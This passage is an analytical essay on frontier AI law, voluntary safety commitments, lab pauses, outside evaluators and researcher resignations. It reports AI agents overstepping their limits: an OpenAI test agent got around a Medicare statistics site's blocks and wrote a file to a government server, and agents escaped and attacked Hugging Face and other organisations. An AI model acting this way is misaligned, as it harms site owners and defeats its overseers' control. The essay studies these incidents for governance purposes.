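The advisers wanted all of this alongside legislation and regulators with enough money and power to enforce it. But in the foreword to a follow-up report, the agency's director general wrote that winning the workforce's commitment was as important as engineered safeguards and formal systems (IAEA (2002)).

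### Whether to go ahead at all

Sears was always going to repair cars, and a nuclear plant exists to make electricity. With a new technology, people can still ask whether anyone should build it and who ought to decide. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten tried to organise those questions in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), which makes four demands of researchers and the institutions that fund them:

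- **Anticipation:** ask early what might happen, including effects that nobody intends.
- **Reflection:** examine your own motives and assumptions, and the limits of what you know.
- **Inclusion:** involve the public and the people your work could affect.
- **Response:** change direction if the answers call for it.

They tried these ideas on a British project called SPICE, which planned to pump water up a hose to a balloon a kilometre high and spray it into the air. The water was harmless, but the test was a step towards a possible method of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. The project's funders set up a review with five criteria, only one of which was complying with regulations. The reviewers were satisfied on safety and regulation but wanted more work on the other three: how the team explained the project, what the research might lead to and what the public thought of it. The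 funders postponed the test, and the team later cancelled it, partly because of a dispute over a patent application.

A company that only complied with the law would have checked the aviation rules and launched the balloon. It would not have found out whether people objected to where the research was heading, or left itself a way to stop if they did.

### What the law required in December 2026

By December 2026, three American states and the European Union had passed laws aimed at frontier developers. New York's law was due to take effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law was due to take effect at the same time, with audits a year later, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

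| Law | Who must comply | What they must publish or submit | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | A safety framework, which they must then follow, and a report on each new frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
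| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | A safety framework | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to the other two states, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Similar to the other two states | Similar to the other two states |
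| EU AI Act and code of practice, in force for these models since August 2025 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | A safety framework and model reports for the EU's AI Office, with public summaries where necessary | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

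The EU's code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they are meeting their duties under the Act. The Act requires them to track and report serious incidents, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A company does not admit wrongdoing by reporting an incident, so it has one less reason to stay silent.

The EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue up to $600 million, while California could fine it only up to $1 million per violation. The developer takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so the bad publicity from a Californian fine probably matters more than the fine itself.

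California's law also depends heavily on what developers choose to promise. The framework must explain how a company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, but the company decides most of the details. Fortune (2026) lists these risks as help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks by AI acting alone, and escape from human control.

### The accusations against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has several times accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Midas said that OpenAI's safety policy called for extra safeguards because of the model's hacking ability, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. Fortune (2026)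 reported that OpenAI admitted the policy's wording was "ambiguous".

In May, OpenAI published a new policy, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the legal requirements. The policy commits OpenAI to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and placing it in one of three tiers for each. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the documents for the next three releases: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed the models under an older policy, but Midas says that policy doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied.

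OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. That would not fully answer the accusation, because SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of the risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks. OpenAI would need to show that its published reports cover the same material under different headings, which looks difficult for loss of control.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." This gives companies an awkward incentive to make vague promises, because detailed promises create detailed legal duties, which are harder to comply with. OpenAI, for example, might have avoided the September accusation by writing a vaguer, worse framework.

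On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's older unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

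SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for that case, because California had already said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blames the governor for vetoing an earlier, broader bill. A developer can therefore face a lawsuit over an incident that it did not have to report to the state. When Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in October, he called developers' duty to prevent such attacks "moral and legal" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

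In Europe, OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required it to, but may not cover future incidents. No court or regulator appears to have found that a frontier developer broke SB 53 or the EU's rules for these models, so the claims against OpenAI remain allegations.

### The Medicare breach

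Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. The agent didn't have the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get unpublished data from one health agency, it turned to a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The site blocked some of the agent's requests, so the agent found a way around the blocks. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the government's server.

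The OpenAI agent's breach of the Medicare website did little direct harm. Jose and Thomas (2026), *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*, reports that the defence minister, Richard Marles, said the website held aggregate statistics and no patient histories or bank details. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Marles compared the agent's behaviour to climbing a fence after being refused entry.

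Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of what happened next, based on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI didn't notice the breach for almost two months. Its security team then found it while reviewing billions of past agent runs, and had documented it by August 12. On September 10 OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff didn't see the email until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it for nine days.

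OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian government about the breach, including up to 54 days to discover it and at least 29 more to report it by email. OpenAI said it spent the time after the discovery "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay and to OpenAI's use of a public mailbox.

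It is not clear whether OpenAI broke Australian law. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but no court has considered the question. The federal police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime. Australia already prohibits breaking into computers, and the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo told Jose and Thomas that governments should consider enforcing such laws before writing new ones.

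Computer misuse laws are difficult to apply to a company that didn't tell its agent to break in. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* says of the Hugging Face attack that victims' duties to report a breach are much the same as before, but that it is uncertain who is responsible for the agent's actions under these laws.

### What the four laws would have required

None of the four laws was written with this incident in mind, and two had not yet taken effect. If they had all applied, and their deadlines had run from August 12, the results would have been:

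- **California:** probably no report. The breach injured nobody and was much less serious than the Hugging Face attack, which the state had already placed below the threshold. If it had qualified, the deadline would have been August 27.
- **New York:** a report by August 15 if the breach counted as a "critical safety incident", but no report if New York understood that term as California does.
- **Illinois:** probably the same uncertainty about reporting. From 2028 an auditor could also find that a developer was failing to monitor its agents as promised, though perhaps months after a breach.
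- **European Union:** possibly a report by August 17. The code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so much would depend on whether this one was serious.

The EU case is particularly uncertain. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that reads aggregate statistics doesn't obviously cause any of these. The Act applies to models on the European market, so a developer could also argue that a model it uses only for internal tests falls outside it.

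A report under these laws would also have gone to a regulator in California, New York or Brussels, and Services Australia would have had to rely on that regulator to pass it on. The deadlines start only when a company discovers an incident, so they would not have shortened the first 54 days, about two-thirds of the delay. A company that monitored its agents badly could even benefit, because no deadline applies to incidents it never discovers.

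### What a responsible leader would have done

A responsible leader would have considered, before the test, what the agent would do when a website blocked it. OpenAI was sending an agent with reduced safeguards onto other people's websites, and some of them were bound to block some of its requests. OpenAI could have tested the agent on copies of the websites, or had a monitor stop it when it tried to get past a block. Services Australia had no say in these decisions, although the test took place partly on its server.

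Once OpenAI knew about the breach, it should have contacted the agency immediately, even if only to say that it had found a probable break-in and was still checking. Its 29-day delay left a hole in a government website that others might have found. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a known weakness and now take about ten hours.

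OpenAI should also have told someone senior about the breach. Sam Altman met Marles in early September, about a week before the company sent the email, according to Head Topics. If Altman didn't know about the breach by then, his staff had failed to tell him for at least two weeks. If he did know, he missed an easy chance to tell the government in person.

Paine described a similar failure at the investment bank Salomon Brothers. In 1991 its top executives learned that a trader had made illegal bids in government bond auctions, and they waited months to tell the authorities. The bank's lawyers could find no law that required the executives to report it. The executives lost their jobs anyway, and the affair cost the bank an estimated $1 billion, partly because customers and lenders stopped trusting it. OpenAI has not suffered anything like that over Medicare, but Australia's government is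 now writing new AI laws with OpenAI as its main example.

OpenAI deserves some credit too. No law specifically required it to search through billions of old agent runs, and a company that cared only about compliance would have had good reason not to. Without that search, the breach might never have come to light. OpenAI also offered to brief the agency and share its evidence.

### The case for leaving it to the law

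Many people would prefer not to depend on that kind of goodwill, for several good reasons. Duties beyond the law are vague. Reasonable people could disagree about whether 29 days was irresponsible, but hardly about whether a company had missed a 72-hour deadline. The IAEA's advisers admitted that the attitudes they wanted were intangible and predicted that everyone in the industry would respond, "But this is what we do already."

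The advisers were probably right about that, since any company can describe itself as careful. Enron had a 64-page code of ethics when it collapsed. The advisers therefore looked for evidence that is harder to fake, such as whether staff follow procedures when a quicker method is available. That helps an inspector who can watch people work, but most of the public can't get inside an AI company.

Extra duties also fall unequally on developers. If one developer spends months checking its old tests and its rival doesn't, the careful one pays more and looks worse. OpenAI has some grounds for complaint. Its admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times is now part of California's case against it. A company that had never counted such incidents would have had no number to disclose. OpenAI's conduct may still justify the lawsuit, but other developers will notice that its checking produced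 evidence against it.

A law that required every developer to look for problems and report them would remove much of this unfairness, and Australia is moving towards one. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly" or for refusing independent checks of their models. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, which should make them more willing to look for problems. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

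This is the right approach for any duty that a legislature can define clearly, such as telling the victim of a break-in within a few days, which shouldn't depend on a chief executive's character. Other duties are harder to define. The Australian government is also considering a new crime, which a company would commit if its model did harm and it had failed to take "reasonable steps" to prevent that harm. A court would have to decide what was reasonable, probably by looking at what careful developers were already doing. If none of them did more than the law required, the court would have little to compare a defendant with.

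Laws also arrive late. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) shows that the recommendation the government accepted in November was only to "consider" making incident reporting mandatory. Ministers don't plan to introduce the legislation until 2027. Until it passes, a developer whose agent breaks into another Australian website will largely decide for itself whether to tell anyone.

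## Whether companies keep promises that no law enforces

Where the law is missing or late, the public depends on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that companies are not legally required to make. Keeping one usually takes time or money. That burden is heaviest when a rival is close behind, which is also when the promise matters most.

### Why a careful team cuts corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this pressure. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

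A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, each team knows the other's capability, and e is 1. The weaker team would score 1.2 if it dropped every precaution, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 without falling behind. At that level, the chance of disaster is 70%. If the leader were ahead by 0.9, it could choose a safety level of 0.9, and the chance would fall to 10%.

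Lower enmity also lets the leader be safer. If e is 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.3 can choose a safety level of 0.6. The weaker team could still win by cutting its own safety below 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because a risky win is worth no more to it than a fairly safe loss. In general, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

Because capabilities are random, the overall risk is an average over all the leads that might occur. With µ at 2 and e at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

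| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

These percentages come from the chosen values of µ and e, so they aren't forecasts, but the pattern is useful. More teams raise the risk because the leader is more likely to have a rival just behind it. Information also raises the risk here, because a team that can see how close the race is knows when cutting corners will help it win. A higher µ lowers the risk, since skill then decides the race and skipping precautions gains a team very little.

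A promise has no effect in this model unless something enforces it, because a less careful team overtakes a leader that keeps a promise to be safer than the equilibrium allows. Real companies have other reasons to be careful, including staff who might leave and customers who might sue, and Amodei's "race to the top" relies on pressures like these. Companies also release many AI models, so they can learn whether a rival kept its word last time. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging teams or agreeing to move away from the equilibrium together.

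The paper's result about information is a problem for anyone who wants companies to be more open. If a company reveals how capable its AI systems are, its rivals learn how close they are. Revealing how careful it is might instead give rivals the assurance they need to be careful too, but the paper's model has no stage at which teams can check on one another.

### Promises to governments

In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded 15 companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, including testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. Apple signed in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers each scored every company independently. They agreed on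 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple did worst with 13%. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and use. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and companies have good reason not to publish details of their defences against theft. Some high scores are also too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because their products didn't generate any. Every company got the point for reporting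 what its models can do, but companies also have a commercial reason to report this, because it advertises their models.

The score for weight security may be a poor measure of how secure the weights are. Anthropic was one of three companies with the highest score, two points out of three. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems in 2026. Nobody reading its public documents in 2024 could have known about these issues.

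Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments for much of this. The White House created no way to monitor them, and some are so vague that almost any action would satisfy them. For example, the companies promised to "protect children", and Meta got the point for this by working with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

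The promises that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to check. Sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more joined later. A safety framework states which risks a developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set thresholds. METR counted 12 of the 20 companies with a published framework in 2025, so two in five had not kept even a promise that only required them to publish a document.

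### Grades from outside reviewers

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, grades companies on a much wider range of conduct in its twice-yearly *AI Safety Index*. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers, including Stuart Russell, graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a survey of the companies. The institute then averaged the reviewers' grades. The table gives the overall results and those for two of the six areas.

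| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

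"Existential safety" covers plans for keeping control of AI much more capable than today's. Nobody has shown how to do that, so low grades for it were likely. The reviewers judged whether a company was doing enough, so a company could keep every promise it made and still get a bad grade. Z.ai and Mistral did fall short of the promise they signed in Seoul. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute was still telling both to publish a full safety framework.

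The exact grades warrant caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several reviewers share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. The four companies that didn't answer the survey received the four lowest scores, so the grades may partly measure willingness to respond. Mistral objects that the method penalises companies that release their weights openly and leave customers to add their own controls.

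The Future of Life Institute's index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. This finding depends much less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can check it by comparing the companies' old policies with their new ones.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known pledge, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. Under the original rule, Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a set threshold of ability unless the company could be certain that the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Such a rule is useful because executives decide before they know how much money a pause would cost them or which rival would benefit.

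In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the rule with more flexible responses. A board member wrote that the company would no longer be tying itself "to the mast", a reference to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The comparison is apt but unflattering, because Ulysses expected to change his mind and told his crew to ignore him when he did. No one could hold Anthropic to its promise in this way, since the people who would want to break it could also rewrite the policy.

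The company's main reason was competition. An executive told Time magazine that it didn't make sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Semafor. The company argued in its new policy that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Futurism, which quotes that passage, links the change to the lack of a strong federal law binding the company's competitors.

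This argument is serious, and it matches what happens in the race model when the leader is more careful than its lead allows. But it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic already had strong rivals and no such law existed. If the argument is right, Anthropic should either not have made the promise or have said from the start that it depended on what others did. People who trusted the company more because of the pledge, including some who chose to work there, had relied on a commitment that it would withdraw when the race got harder.

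The revised policy still has thresholds, and outsiders already disagree with Anthropic about one of them. In August 2026 the company published a report on its models' risks, including the risk that AI would speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' findings. She thought Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had probably been passed, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Such a dispute could decide whether training stopped under a rule like the one from 2023, but flexible responses allow Anthropic to concede that a threshold has been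 passed and continue training.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, under which it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

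OpenAI's clause governs how well it must protect a dangerous model, whereas Anthropic's revision governs whether to stop building one. OpenAI's clause requires a public announcement, so the company could not use it quietly without breaking its own policy, but OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions for using it are met. If every developer adopted a similar clause, all of them could lower their safeguards until they were only slightly better than those of the least careful company.

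A promise that depends on rivals can also encourage caution, as when company heads say they would stop if others did. But neither of these policies included a way to find out what rivals were doing.

### The pauses of 2026

Several companies slowed down in 2026, although no law required it. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI announced on August 18 that it was pausing some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It later reported that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on September 28 after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

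The public knows about these pauses mainly from OpenAI, which had no embedded evaluators at the time to confirm them. The two training pauses together lasted less than four weeks, and the first covered only part of the company's training. Cancelling a finished model was probably more expensive, since OpenAI had already paid to train it, but the company had a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November 19, about seven weeks later.

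Anthropic also paused some work after its models broke into three organisations during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly suspended its own tests, and stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. Anthropic had resumed most of that training by the time it disclosed the pause, around the start of September. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic was the second of the leading labs to reveal such a pause.

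This pause was too narrow to stop Anthropic's main work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October. The pause still had some value because it targeted the kinds of training and testing that seemed most dangerous. But "paused some training" is easy to misread as "stopped building more powerful models", which Anthropic did not do.

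### The six-week delay and the 14-day wait

The delay Amodei announced on November 30 was broader. Anthropic moved the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety and security work isn't ready by then. Mathur reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It has also built restricted computing clusters to make its weights harder to steal. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects are continuing, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

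So far the evidence for the delay is Amodei's statement. METR's staff inside the company are well placed to check it, but outsiders can't see whether a training run has started. Anthropic loses time against its rivals by waiting, and the staff who moved are no longer making the next model more capable. Investors didn't seem alarmed. According to a Reuters story in Business Standard, Anthropic's shares rose about 10% that day, though the shares may have risen for other reasons.

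How much a six-week delay slows a company depends on how fast it was progressing. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on capability benchmarks had been growing at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would still bring about as much progress as 1.7 years at the earlier rate. Progress won't stop entirely, since only one training run is on hold.

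Amodei said that the 14-day wait before a new model may help build more capable ones was an experiment, and that the company might lengthen it. Nobody could have verified a full wait by early December, because even a wait that began on the day of the announcement would have lasted until December 14.

In METR's interviews and informal polls, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports. That was double their estimate for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. If a 14-day wait kept them on a model like Mythos 5, they would therefore lose roughly seven days' worth of work with the better one. The true loss is probably smaller, because people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them and the company as a whole was advancing only about twice as fast. By the same calculation,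 they would lose 30 to 45 days during the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require. That may help explain why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself while its rivals had no wait.

Amodei doesn't claim that steps like these are enough. He thinks a single developer that doesn't follow good safety standards could endanger the public, even if most others do.

### The first embedded evaluators

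Without outside checks, a company can describe its own restraint however it likes. In October 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to let in evaluators of the kind Amodei had proposed, a type of step that a White House accord had also encouraged in September. Six METR employees received roughly the access he had described but could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

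The rules on publication may matter more than the access itself. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can require METR to remove information in certain narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. These terms took some negotiating. CNA notes reports from earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, still needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

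Karpf's question about who would pay the evaluators has a fairly good answer here. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It is also well funded, reporting in August about $71 million in new commitments over six months. But Anthropic chose METR, and no law would stop the company from choosing a friendlier evaluator later.

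METR's first big test came from a separate project that began before the embedded arrangement. For about 11 weeks, its researchers studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They estimated the company's speed and concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" it. METR published this on November 5, two weeks before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. If Anthropic had controlled its evaluators, it would probably not have chosen to release such a finding then.

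Readers still have to take much of it on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said that publishing would risk "handing out a roadmap". The race model partly supports this, since rivals who learn how close they are may take more risks. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive mattered.

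Deeper access seems to make this problem worse. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. They saw only the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic removed nothing. The researchers with much better access had more to tell the public but could show less of it. A government inspector with that access would also struggle to show the public the evidence, but could at least share it with other officials.

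OpenAI has followed with what Mowshowitz's *AI #195* calls "somewhat embedded evaluators". If these evaluators can publish on similar terms, each company will have some independent evidence about the other. Neither company had such evidence when it weakened its earlier promises.

### Releases went on

Critics point out that the companies calling for a slowdown kept releasing better models. On June 5, 2026, Anthropic published a paper calling for a coordinated slowdown among frontier labs. Four days later it released Claude Fable 5, which topped every major benchmark, according to The Next Web. On November 9, three weeks before Amodei announced the training delay, Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. OpenAI and Google also had new models that month.

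Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed the general release of some advanced models because they did not meet its standards, and had limited the internal use of another while testing continued. He can also reply that he asked for slower progress, not an end to new products. Releasing a trained model doesn't make it more capable, but selling it pays for the next one, and every strong release gives rivals something to catch up with or learn from.

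Releases are also a poor measure of restraint because companies use their strongest models internally first. A developer could withhold new models from sale for a year and still use them to build better ones, which is the danger that worries Amodei most. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed is a better guide than release dates because it includes unreleased models. By that estimate, the company accelerated during the months when it called for everyone to slow down. METR's data ended in late October, before the six-week delay, so it can't show whether Anthropic has slowed down since.

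## What researchers owe: staying, speaking out or leaving

The staff who produced Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 included hundreds who had publicly asked for a way to slow AI down. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of the choices open to people in their position. Exit means leaving an organisation, and voice means trying to change it by complaining, arguing or organising others. Loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave and readier to speak. A complaint carries more weight if the person making it might quit, but if quitting is too easy, the people who care most leave first and few remain to complain.

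Leaving works less well when an organisation's work endangers everybody. Someone who stops buying a bad car no longer has to deal with it, but a researcher who quits an AI company still lives with whatever it builds. Hirschman thought people in that position might do better to resign publicly and oppose the organisation from outside.

He also thought that the more harm an organisation could do, the more firmly those who stay believe they must remain to prevent the worst, so leaving gets harder as the reasons for it grow. One of his examples was the American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government. Their colleagues came to see them as the usual doubters and discounted their objections because they were predictable.

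### Three precedents

In late 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when the Nazis took power, saw that a chain reaction might make a bomb possible, and he asked physicists in several countries not to publish results about chain reactions. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and in April 1939 it published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which helps determine whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. Within days, German physicists were writing to their government about uranium.

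The secrecy effort revived in 1940, when American physicists set up a committee to screen sensitive papers. Szilard also got Fermi's group to withhold its finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists got a discouraging result from impure graphite and relied on scarce heavy water instead, though historians disagree about how much this slowed them. Secrecy may therefore have hindered the German bomb programme, but it did not stop the American one, which Szilard had helped to start.

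Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, and he left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on building one. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled that the authorities let him go on condition that he didn't tell his colleagues why. The project carried on without him, but leaving freed him to work against nuclear weapons. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists discussed arms control, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation. An AI researcher who expects superintelligence within a few years can't count on having that long to influence events after leaving.

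The biologists did best. In 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the results might include dangerous microbes, and scientists appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, where AI researchers would gather in 2017, and replaced the moratorium with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these rules into guidelines in 1976 and could withhold grants from laboratories that ignored them.

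Berg's group had advantages that AI researchers lack. Few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public money, and there were hardly any products to delay. The organisers also made agreement easier by leaving biological weapons off the agenda. AI researchers are closer to Szilard's position, because one well-equipped team that refuses to hold back can undo everyone else's restraint.

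### The case for leaving

Jacob Coxon spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. On September 8, 2026, he announced that he was leaving the industry. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He said many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped the stakes. He said Anthropic's staff had, but they thought nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

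Coxon replies to them, in a quote in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), that trying to solve alignment in a hurry "should require extraordinary confidence" that no better course exists. He also thinks a private company should not be the one to start such a gamble.

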